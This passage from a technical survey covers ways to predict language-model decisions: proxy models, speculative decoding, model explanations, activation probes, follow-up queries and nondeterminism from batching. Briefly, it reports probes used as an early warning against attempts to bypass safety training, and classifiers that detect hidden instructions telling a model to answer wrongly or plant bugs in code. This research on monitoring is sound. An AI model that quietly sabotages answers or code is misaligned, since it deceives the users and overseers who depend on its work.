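
How much the proxy helps depends on its accuracy. In the example, the 100 target runs alone would have given a standard error of 5.0 points, and adding the proxy reduced it as much as about 32 more target runs would have. A proxy that disagreed with the target on only 5% of complaints would have reduced the standard error to 2.2 points, the same as running the target on 500 complaints.

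Skipping the correction can bias the result. Kim and colleagues used models as judges by treating each judge's answers as correct. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

Active testing also uses the proxy, known in this field as a surrogate, to choose the sample. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) wanted to estimate a target's average loss on text-classification tasks while collecting as few correct labels as possible. They showed the surrogate a few labeled examples in its prompt and had it predict the label of every text. They then sampled texts more often when the target's expected loss on them was high, and gave those texts less weight in the average to compensate. If the first text drawn is twice as likely to come up as under uniform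 sampling from a large pool, its loss counts about half as much. A poor surrogate makes the estimate noisier, but the weights keep it unbiased.

Berrada and colleagues tested the method with Llama 2 7B or 70B as the surrogate for Llama 2 targets. Across all their settings, it reduced the estimation error by a median of 32% compared with random sampling. The 7B surrogate worked well for targets ten times its size, and Llama 2 models also worked as surrogates for the newer Gemma 3. The main failure came when the 70B model was the surrogate for a 70B target on a set of movie reviews. Berrada and colleagues traced this failure to many incorrect labels in that data set.

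*CELEUS* (2026) describes a similar method that combines selective sampling with a correction like the one in the refund example. The method also produces a confidence interval that remains valid however often the evaluator checks it, so evaluation can stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough. It reached the desired precision with 54% to 62% fewer evaluated samples than earlier methods. Part of this reduction came from using surrogates with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which improved efficiency by 10% to 23% when the targets were larger models.

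These savings are mostly in labels, which often require human work. *CELEUS* and the standard form of active testing both run the target on the entire pool before sampling. A predictor who wants to avoid running the target on the whole pool needs Berrada and colleagues' variant, in which the surrogate also replaces the target during selection, so the target runs only on the selected texts.

### Speculative decoding

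Companies use small models to predict large ones, token by token, to generate text faster. In speculative decoding, a small draft model writes the next few tokens, and the large target model scores all of them in a single pass. The target keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own, and the draft model continues from there. Checking several tokens at once takes much less time than generating them one by one. As *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) explains, the rule for accepting tokens preserves the target's probabilities exactly.

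Let p(x) be the target's probability for token x and q(x) the draft model's. The draft model samples a token from q, and the system accepts it with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). The probability that the draft model proposes x and the system accepts it is therefore q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)), which equals the smaller of p(x) and q(x). Adding this up over the vocabulary gives the acceptance rate:

α = Σₓ min(p(x), q(x)).

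Suppose the next token determines what happens to a refund request.

| Next token | Target | Draft model | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Deny | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Escalate | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The acceptance rate is 80%. The system always accepts "approve" and "escalate", and accepts "deny" half the time because the draft model proposes it twice as often as the target model would. After a rejection, the system samples from the tokens that the draft model proposes too rarely, in proportion to the shortfall. Here "approve" is the only such token, so its total probability rises to 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, which matches the target model.

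An acceptance rate of 80% overstates how often the draft model predicts the target's choice. If both models sampled independently, they would choose the same token only 44% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1), and no forecast made without the random draws could be right more than 70% of the time. The acceptance rate can be higher because the system lets the draft token become the target's choice whenever that keeps the target's overall probabilities correct, rather than comparing it with a choice the target has already made. Under greedy decoding, as *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026) points out, the system accepts a token only if it is the target's top choice. In the example, both models rank "approve" first, so they would always agree.

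If the system accepts each token with probability α, the expected number of accepted tokens in a draft of length D is α + α² + … + α^D. When α is 80%, the system accepts an average of 2.7 tokens from a five-token draft, and accepts all five 33% of the time.

Published acceptance figures are hard to compare because they measure different things. Many papers report the acceptance length, the number of draft tokens accepted per check. *Super Apriel* (2026) instead divides the expected number of tokens generated per check by the length of the draft. According to *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026), the widely used programs TensorRT-LLM and SGLang also offer relaxed rules that accept a draft token if the target's probability for it comes within a certain margin. Acceptance rates under these rules overestimate how closely the models agree.

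For a compressed copy, the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives a rough lower limit on acceptance under the exact rule, because the rejection rate is at most the square root of half the divergence (Pinsker's inequality). An average divergence of 0.03 per token, roughly what 4-bit compression causes, therefore implies an average acceptance rate of at least 88%.

*Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (2026) found that the acceptance rate of small independent draft models did not fall as a reasoning trace got longer. Other researchers had found a decline with specially trained draft models, and attributed it to training those models on shorter texts than they later had to continue.

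### Why matching tokens can hide different decisions

A high acceptance rate is weak evidence that a draft model would make the same decision as the target, because most tokens in a reply are easy to predict. If the support agent writes a 200-token message and only one token determines whether the customer gets a refund, two models can agree on 99.5% of tokens and still make opposite decisions.

The draft and target models also tend to disagree where the target is uncertain. *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (2026) compared accepted tokens with the rejected ones that followed them, for three families of draft models, and found that the target's probabilities tended to be more spread out at the rejected positions. The target's probabilities are also spread out when a decision is close, so the acceptance rate at the token that settles the decision is likely to be lower than the average for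 the whole text.

Speculative decoding also doesn't show how far the draft model would stray on its own, because the target replaces every token it rejects and the draft model continues from the corrected text. A proxy has to continue from its own text. If it matched the target at each token with 99% probability, it would get through a 500-token reasoning trace without a difference less than 1% of the time. Most differences would be harmless changes of wording, but any of them could lead the reasoning to a different conclusion.

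Low token agreement can be misleading too, because two models can word the same decision differently. The predictor should therefore compare complete decisions. *Super Apriel* calculates token acceptance rates using only texts that the target has already produced, so developers can store those texts once and test many draft models on them. Similarly, a firm with a log of 500 refund decisions can run any number of proxies on the logged complaints and count how many decisions match.

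Speculative decoding by itself makes a full simulation faster but doesn't let the predictor skip it, since the target model still has to check every token.

### Forecasting from the target's explanations

An analyst can use the target's explanation of an earlier decision when predicting another. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested how much this helps. They asked 18 target models to answer questions based on real data sets, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee is about to leave, and to explain their answers. Five predictor models then received the question, the target's answer and a second question that differed in at most two details. They predicted the target's answer to the second question, once without the explanation and once with it. The test used 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven data sets.

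Mayne and colleagues measured the benefit as the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For GPT-5.2, the explanation raised the predictors' average accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%. This closed 35% of the 27.5-point gap to perfect accuracy. Across the 18 targets, this normalized gain ranged from 11% for Qwen3 0.6B to 37% for Gemma 3 4B.

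One example shows how a model's explanation can help a predictor. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized how recently the employee had joined, while Claude's mentioned salary, an entry-level job, age and education. In the second question, the employee had been there longer and had more education. All five predictors forecast GPT-5.2's answer to that question correctly when they saw its own explanation, and incorrectly when they saw Claude's.

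On average, though, another model's explanation was almost as useful as the target's own. When Mayne and colleagues replaced the target's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, the normalized gain fell by 2 to 4 percentage points, leaving 88% to 95% of the benefit, depending on the family. Most of the benefit therefore came from a reasonable account of why someone might give that answer. A predictor with only the target's answers could ask another model to explain them and keep most of the gain.

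The benefit also depended on the predictor. In the table, the last column is the normalized gain calculated from each predictor's accuracy.

| Predictor | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% |

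Gemini 3 Flash without an explanation was as accurate as Gemma 3 27B with one, so switching to a stronger analyst helped about as much as providing explanations. None of the five models was among the most capable available at the time, and a frontier model might have gained even less from an explanation.

The predictors expected every target to change its answer more often than it did, and part of the gain came from correcting this mistake. When the target's answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly forecast a change 39% of the time without the explanation and 20% of the time with it. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 17% and 12%. Telling the predictors to expect fewer changes might have achieved some of this improvement without any explanation.

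For some explanations, every predictor's forecast was wrong. This happened for 15% of explanations from Qwen3 0.6B and about 6% to 9% of those from the larger commercial models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car would stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course and explained that, with equal numbers, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

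Randomness in the targets' answers explains only part of the remaining error. For Qwen3-32B, the explanations produced a normalized gain of 36%, compared with a noise ceiling of 78%. For Gemma 3 27B, the gain was 35% and the ceiling was 91%.

### Studies in which explanations helped little

Karvonen and colleagues looked for unexpected behavior in target models' responses to real users' prompts, then asked predictors whether a certain edit to the prompt would substantially change how often the behavior occurred. Five predictors, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, did no better when they also saw the target's explanation of its behavior. Karvonen and colleagues then trained the targets to explain themselves. The new explanations helped the weakest predictors, but they were specific, confident and often wrong, which misled the strongest.

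The strength of the predictors can't fully account for the difference from Mayne and colleagues' results, since even the weak ones gained nothing from the untrained targets' explanations. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the kind of task matters. A question about heart disease lists a few medical facts, and an explanation that includes the important ones shows which changes would affect the answer. The causes of unexpected behavior are harder to guess, and the target may not mention them. For example, when Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14, it picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. But the show was also first on the list, and when Karvonen and colleagues moved it to the end, Qwen picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

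Mayne and colleagues' results also vary by subject in a way that supports this view. The normalized gain averaged 43% for questions about diabetes but only 6% for dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit. On the dilemmas, explanations from Gemma 3 12B made forecasts worse, with a normalized gain of −30%.

The gain also depends on how much the new question differs from the explained one. In Mayne and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-32B, it shrank as more details changed. Hong and Roth (2026) used less similar pairs of questions in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. They gave three small models a question about a Wikipedia passage, then had GPT-5 mini forecast the models' answers to another question, chosen at random, about the same passage. The table shows how much different kinds of explanation improved the share of forecasts that matched the answer exactly.

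| What the predictor saw | Improvement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The sentence that influenced the answer most | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The word that influenced the answer most | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Explanations written after the answer helped little, probably because a reason for one answer seldom applies to a different question. The step-by-step reasoning helped much more. In one case, the model wrote that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. Without this reasoning, the predictor guessed that the model would say the Eastern office was founded in 1890. With it, the predictor correctly forecast that the model would decline to give a date. Llama's reasoning improved forecasts of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models'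 answers by 18.2 points on average, so about three quarters of the gain came from help with the passage itself and didn't depend on whose reasoning it was.

Reasoning traces don't always help more than explanations. For the Qwen3 models, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations, which averaged 135 words, led to better forecasts than traces, which averaged 722. An earlier study, Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), found almost no difference between the two. Both improved forecasts of yes-or-no answers by about 30 percentage points for a weak predictor model and 15 for a stronger one, and both also helped human participants.

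Those gains are larger than in the other studies, perhaps partly because of how Hong and Roth scored the forecasts. On one set of questions, the weak predictor was right only 40.5% of the time without an explanation, worse than a coin toss. The predictors could decline to guess, so an explanation could raise their score just by making them more willing to answer. The gains also depended on how Hong and Roth had altered the original question, and the type of alteration that produced the largest gain differed between the weak and strong predictors.

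Some kinds of explanation can't help with a real forecast, because producing them requires running the target on the same input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains two models to imitate a target, one of them with explanations that mark the important parts of the input, and scores the explanations by the difference in the two models' accuracy. The model trained with explanations also receives them when it is tested on new cases. Finding out which parts of a new complaint influenced the target generally requires running the target on that complaint, which would already reveal the decision.

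A weaker version of this problem affects every analyst that relies on the target's answer to a related question. If no such answer is on record, getting one costs about as much as asking the target the real question. The method saves money when a log already contains similar cases, or when one explained answer can be used to predict the answers to many small variations of the question. A firm with a year of refund decisions on file, for example, already has similar cases, and it can test the analyst by hiding some of the decisions and asking it to predict them.

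## Reading the decision from the model's internal state

A predictor with access to the weights can run the target model on the prompt, stop before it writes anything, and look for the decision in its activations. The model processes all the prompt's tokens in one forward pass, whereas each token of a reasoning trace needs its own. With a 500-token complaint and a 3,000-token trace, processing the prompt takes roughly a seventh of the arithmetic of the full run and a much smaller share of the time. The saving is small if the prompt is long and the trace is short, as when an agent reads a 20,000-token file and reasons for 300 tokens.

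### Training a linear probe

The standard tool is a linear probe. The predictor runs the target model to the end on several hundred prompts and records each decision. For each prompt, the predictor also saves the activations at the last token in one layer of the network, a list **x** of typically a few thousand numbers. The probe is a logistic regression, like the formulas fitted to past choices, but with activations in place of attributes:

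P(tool call) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(**w** · **x** + b))).

The product **w** · **x** is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by a weight, and b is a constant. As with those formulas, the predictor fits **w** and b to most of the recorded decisions and tests the probe on the rest. The labels must be the decisions the model made, including its mistakes, or the probe will learn to predict the correct answer instead of the model's.

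A probe's accuracy depends on which token and layer it uses. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025), probes on tokens near the start of a question did little better than chance, and accuracy jumped at the final tokens. Early layers gave poor results, and whether middle or late layers worked better depended on the task. Fewer than 1,000 examples were often enough to train a probe.

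Researchers usually evaluate probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For tool calls, this is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case where the model called a tool than to a randomly chosen case where it didn't. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Since AUROC measures only ranking, a probe with a high AUROC still needs a good threshold to make yes-or-no forecasts.

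A probe can also score well for uninteresting reasons. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, used several controls against this, including choosing the best layer using only the training data and training a classifier on the words of the prompt alone. The classifier is especially useful to someone predicting the target's decisions, because if it forecasts them as well as the probe does, they don't need the weights or to run the target at all.

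### Decisions that show before the reasoning

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested whether probes can forecast a tool call before a model starts to reason. They worked mainly on Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, using two benchmarks, When2Call and a set drawn from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). In each question, the model gets a request and a list of tools. Sometimes a tool fits the request, and sometimes the model should answer directly, ask for missing information or say that it can't help. They trained separate probes for different layers and for nine positions, from just before the first reasoning token to the decision itself. They tested each probe on held-out cases, a fifth of the data at a time.

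Before any reasoning, the best layer's AUROC was above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. It dropped about 5% of the way into the reasoning trace and returned to nearly 1 by the end. Predictions made before the reasoning agreed with those made at its end more than 80% of the time, and the final predictions almost always matched what the model did. Predicting from the prompt alone would therefore have been wrong in up to a fifth of cases, despite the high AUROC. For a third model, GPT-OSS-20B, the early and final predictions agreed less often.

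Part of this success probably comes from the text of the prompt. Some When2Call questions may list no tools, which would make it easy to predict from the text that the model won't call one. Esakkiraja and colleagues' main results don't include a comparison with predictions from the text alone, so it is unclear how much the activations added.

The researchers also tested whether the activations influence the decision. They took the average difference between the activations that preceded a tool call and those that didn't, and added or subtracted a multiple of it while the model ran. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the change. In one case, a user asked for a song and the only available tool controlled the volume. The model originally declined, but after the change it set the volume to 100.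 A similar change based on an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions. The experiment shows that this pattern of activations affects the decision, but because the researchers kept making the change throughout the reasoning, it doesn't show that the model had decided before it began to reason.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tried to predict models' final answers to yes-or-no questions from their activations at the last token before the reasoning. They averaged the activations that preceded "yes" and those that preceded "no", then scored each new case by how closely its activations aligned with the difference between the two averages. They used five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, with 500 questions per task for training and 500 for testing. The last column of the table shows the average change in the models' accuracy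 when they reasoned instead of answering at once.

| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Change in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Spot an anachronism in a statement about history | 0.988 to 1.000 | +1.2 points |
| Judge whether a social interaction is acceptable | 0.993 to 0.998 | −0.2 points |
| Judge whether a sentence about sports is plausible | 0.808 to 0.961 | +9.4 points |
| Decide whether a conclusion follows from premises | 0.688 to 0.878 | +9.7 points |

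Cox and colleagues conclude that early readings are weaker on tasks where reasoning helps more, but the relationship is loose. Reasoning helped about as much with sports as with logic, yet the sports answers were much easier to read in advance. On the logic task, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, 24 points, and had the highest AUROC.

The models generated their answers at temperature 0.7, and a probe at the end of the prompt cannot predict the random draws that follow. The nearly perfect scores on two tasks therefore also show that sampling rarely changed the answer on those tasks.

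### Forecasting only when the probe is confident

A predictor can use the probe when the probe's confidence is high enough and run the target model in full otherwise. Ashok and May set the confidence threshold from the probe's past errors, using a method based on conformal prediction.

In its standard form, conformal prediction needs a validation set of cases that the probe was not trained on. Suppose there are 99 of them and the predictor accepts a 10% error rate. For each case, the predictor computes a score

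s = 1 − (the probability that the probe gave to the decision the model made),

so a high score means a bad forecast. The predictor sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold. If that is 0.7, the forecast for a new case lists every decision to which the probe gives a probability of at least 30%. With probabilities of 80% for a refund and 20% for a refusal, the list contains only the refund. With 60% and 40%, it contains both, and the predictor has to run the model to find out.

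The list contains the model's actual decision at least 90% of the time if the new case is exchangeable with the validation cases, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest. The guarantee can fail if the cases change, for example when a product recall brings in a new kind of complaint.

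The 90% covers all cases, including those where the list contains both options and so can't be wrong. If 60% of the lists contain both, all the errors fall among the other 40%, and up to a quarter of those single-option forecasts could be wrong.

In their preprint's experiments, Ashok and May chose the lowest confidence level at which at least 90% of the forecasts the probe made on the validation set were right. On new cases, the probe made a forecast if its confidence reached that level, and otherwise the target model ran as usual. The standard guarantee doesn't automatically apply to this rule. A level can meet the 90% requirement by luck, especially if few validation cases reach it, so 90% is better understood as a target than as a proven minimum. When the probe forecast whether the model would follow a required output format, the share of correct forecasts fell as low as 84% on one data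 set.

Ashok and May applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B on 27 text-classification data sets, with the model writing an explanation before each answer. The method reduced the number of forward passes by 65% on average. Using the probe's forecast as the answer lowered accuracy by at most 1.34 percentage points and raised it slightly on average. However, the accuracy results overstate how well the probe predicts the model's answers. The model tended to be wrong where the probe mispredicted it, so some bad forecasts didn't lower accuracy.

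The share of cases in which the probe was confident enough to make a forecast varied widely. When predicting whether the model would refuse a request or decline to answer, the probe made a forecast for 83% of the prompts in a set of harmful and harmless requests, but for only 15% of the questions in one set where some were unanswerable. More than 90% of these forecasts were right. When predicting whether the model would be confident in its answer, the probe typically made a forecast in only about 4% of cases. It also did somewhat worse on questions that led to longer outputs. The published version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* reports that an early-warning system built on such probes reduced successful attempts to get around the model's safety training by 91%.

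### Decisions that form during the reasoning

Some decisions can't be read from the activations at the prompt because the model hasn't yet computed them. Mendi and Bent studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. With Qwen3-8B, predicting the decision from activations before the reasoning gave an AUROC of 0.664, barely above the 0.631 from the text alone. The score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning trace and reached 0.976 only at the end, when the model had already completed almost the whole run.

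For comparison, Mendi and Bent trained a version of the model to make the same choice without reasoning. A probe could read its decision at the prompt with an AUROC of 0.997, but, as with self-prediction, a forecast saves no computation when the model decides immediately. The original model's immediate answers were also a poor substitute for its reasoned ones, since without reasoning it spoke at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23% with reasoning.

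The results for reasoning came from only 196 short, reconstructed conversations. On complete conversations, the early activations did add some information beyond the text. But a probe trained on the short conversations performed near chance on the complete ones, so probes, like fitted formulas, need to be trained on the kind of cases they will forecast.

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) give an example where reasoning reverses a model's choice. They had models play 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Playing against itself, Llama 3 70B cooperated in every round when it answered directly and defected almost every time when it reasoned first. Predicting its reasoned choice from its direct one would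 therefore have been wrong almost every time.

Even within one pass, the apparent choice can change from layer to layer. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos converted the activations at each layer of Llama 3 8B into probabilities of cooperating and defecting, as if that layer were the last. Defecting was more probable up to layer 23. The probability of cooperating then rose to 95% at layer 30 and fell to 39% at the final layer. A trained probe can account for such reversals because it learns which choice usually follows a given pattern of activations.

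### Reading partway through the trace

If the prompt isn't enough, the predictor can let the model reason for a while and then read its internal state. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, did this with DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. Linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance, but attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token so far, worked well. The dip that Esakkiraja and colleagues saw early in the trace may therefore come partly from reading one token at a time rather than from the model becoming less sure.

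Attention probes could predict the models' answers well from the start of the reasoning on MMLU, a test that mostly requires recalling facts. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes' predictions started near chance and improved gradually. Stopping the model once the probe's confidence was high cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy.

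Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked only at traces where reasoning made a large difference to the answer. They cut each trace after every sentence and made the model answer immediately. The model's confidence usually jumped in a single sentence, after which its answer stayed the same. On average, the jump came 13% to 23% of the way through the trace for a Gemma 4 model and 43% to 68% of the way for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the task. Finding it this way requires an extra answer for every sentence, but a probe can estimate where it occurs as the model writes. Stopping there saved up to 55% of the trace.

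A reading taken mid-trace can pick up an option the model is about to mention and then reject. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers. They took readings just before the trace first named a wrong candidate, and only if it had not yet named the right one. A probe trained to identify the next candidate named was right 97% of the time, while one trained to identify the final answer was right 22% of the time, compared with 19% by chance. Readings taken at the prompt identified the final answer no better than chance, although the model got 98.7% of the puzzles right after writing out its reasoning. With Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate, so the problem depends on the model, the task or the probe.

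Early readings work best when the model can decide by recognizing something familiar, such as a request that matches an available tool, a harmful request or a fact it has learned. They work worst when each step depends on the result of the one before, or when the model has to weigh a situation with no clear cue, as in deciding when to interrupt a conversation. A support agent's decision about an item plainly under warranty can probably be read at the prompt, but one that requires working out dates and payments across several orders probably can't.

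### Follow-up questions to a closed model

An outsider usually can't see a model's activations. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, use the model's answers to extra questions instead. After the target model answers a question, the predictor asks it about 50 fixed yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" Each one is a separate query that includes the original question and the answer. The predictor records the probability of "yes":

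zⱼ = P(yes | original question, answer, follow-up question j).

A linear classifier then uses these probabilities as a probe uses activations. Unlike verbal self-prediction, this method doesn't require the model's statements about itself to be true. If the model always answers that it is correct, but gives that answer a slightly lower probability when it is wrong, the classifier can use the difference. If the interface doesn't return probabilities, the predictor can estimate them by asking each question several times and counting the answers. In one test, this lowered the AUROC by less than 0.02.

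The classifier predicted whether answers to math word problems were correct with an AUROC of 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.73 for GPT-4o-mini. On programming problems, the AUROC was 0.68 for GPT-3.5 and 0.79 for GPT-4o-mini. For open-ended factual questions, the method often did better than classifiers with access to the model's activations.

However, the follow-up questions come after the target has answered, and the classifier predicts whether the answer is correct, not what it will be. On the same math and programming problems, asking the model one question about its confidence before it answered scored 0.48 to 0.55, about the same as guessing. A predictor could ask all 50 questions about an immediate answer and train the classifier to predict the decision the model makes after reasoning, but Sam and colleagues did not test this.

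Probes trained on correctness also don't always identify which answer the model will give. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025), a probe applied after only four tokens of reasoning predicted whether Qwen3-8B would solve a math problem, with an AUROC of 0.84. But knowing that the model will get a four-option question wrong still leaves three possible answers.

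Follow-up questions are more directly useful for checking that the target is still the same model. Sam and colleagues' classifiers were 87% to 93% accurate at detecting hidden instructions to answer yes-or-no questions incorrectly, and 99% to 100% accurate at detecting instructions to put bugs into code. They could also often distinguish models of different sizes from the same family. A predictor that relies on an old record could use such a test to detect that the provider has changed the model or its instructions.

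### What one pass can't compute

Complexity theory limits what can be read from a model's internal state as it processes the prompt. Most language models are transformers, which have the same number of layers however long the input is. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) shows that, with realistic limits on numerical precision, one pass through a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed and their size grows at most polynomially with the length of the input.

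A reasoning trace removes this limit because each new token becomes input for another pass. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) work out how much a slightly idealized transformer gains from writing intermediate steps before it answers an input of length n.

| Intermediate steps | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
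| About log n | At most the problems solvable with logarithmic memory |
| Proportional to n | Among other things, everything a finite-state machine can |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

Suppose a prompt describes a long series of n rearrangements of five cups and asks for the cups' final order. A model can solve this by writing down the order after each rearrangement, so the number of steps is proportional to n. As *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) notes, computer scientists widely conjecture that this problem lies outside TC⁰.

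Suppose a probe could read the final answer from the model's internal state after one pass over the prompt, for every such series, however long. A linear probe adds up weighted numbers and compares the total with a threshold, which a circuit of fixed depth can also do. The pass and the probe together would then solve the cup problem within TC⁰, contradicting the conjecture. So if the conjecture is true, no reading from a single pass can be right on every input. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same limit applies to any fixed number of passes.

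This result has little bearing on ordinary choices. It guarantees only that at least one forecast will be wrong when inputs can grow without limit. He and colleagues point out that, on some tasks that one pass can't solve for every input, it can still be right on all but a vanishing share of inputs. On other tasks, one pass does no better than guessing once the input is long enough. In their experiments with small transformers trained on problems like the cup example, models without a reasoning trace did well on short inputs and failed on longer ones, and models with more layers handled longer inputs before failing. Most refund decisions depend on a few facts in a prompt of limited length, so the theory doesn't rule out a probe that is always right.

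On hard math problems, reasoning often changes a model's answer. When He and colleagues erased the reasoning traces of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of competition problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. The answers with and without the trace must have differed on at least 52% of the problems, so the immediate answer would have been a poor predictor of the reasoned one.

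The limit also does not apply to predictors that use other methods. A short computer program can track five cups through a million rearrangements, so it can predict the answer of any model that solves the problem correctly, without running that model.

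## Why the same model can answer the same prompt differently

With greedy decoding, a full simulation should reproduce the original run word for word, because the software makes no random draws and the scores depend only on fixed weights and a fixed prompt. But commercial services don't guarantee this. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that even at temperature zero "identical inputs may produce different outputs across API calls". Some reasoning models don't accept temperature zero, according to *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation.

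### Rounding and the order of addition

A computer stores most numbers with a limited number of digits, so it has to round the results of many additions. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) illustrates this with decimal numbers of three significant digits. The exact sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, which the computer rounds to 1,250.

This rounding makes the total depend on the order of addition. Suppose the computer has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,230 and 4 first, it gets 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230. Adding the other 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

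Language models commonly run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that is precise to only two or three decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next number above 1 that bfloat16 can store is about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is just enough for the total to round up to 1.0078 when it adds 1. If it adds 1 to 0.0016 first, the result rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 leaves it at 1. In float32, a more precise 32-bit format, both orders give the same total.

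### From server load to a different word

A provider's server processes requests from many users together in a batch, because graphics chips (GPUs) are most efficient when they do a lot of work at once. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.

The batch size affects how the chip divides up its additions. With a large batch, there are enough sums to give every core whole ones to calculate. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then combine their partial totals. This changes the order in which the same numbers are added, which can change the last digits of the result.

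These differences carry through the network to the logits. They usually don't affect the text, because the highest-scoring token is far enough ahead of the others. But when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one scores highest. Yuan and colleagues give an example where two greedy runs split. One run gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The gap between the two logits was about 0.12 in the first run and almost zero in the second. After the split, the runs were continuing different texts.

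The GPU programs that language models normally use to generate text combine their partial totals in a fixed order. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical every time. Some other GPU programs add results in the order the cores finish, which is unpredictable. A common mistake is to treat this as the whole explanation for why a model's answers differ, and Thinking Machines Lab quotes a description by Yuan and colleagues as an example.

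A server that received the same requests in the same batches would therefore give the same answers. A user sees different answers because other people's requests change the batch. According to Thinking Machines Lab, this also happens on other kinds of processors. The variation requires both rounding and changes in the batch, although *GYROval* attributes it to batching rather than rounding. Rounding makes the result depend on the order of addition, and that order usually changes only when the batch does.

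*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) tested this by processing each text twice alone and then in a batch. The two solo runs always produced the same top token, but the batched run sometimes produced a different one. Batching could also explain the results of the Polish tool-use study described earlier, in which identical prompts at different points in a run often got different outputs, but a rerun of the whole set matched exactly. The rerun may have recreated the same batches.

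### A thousand greedy answers

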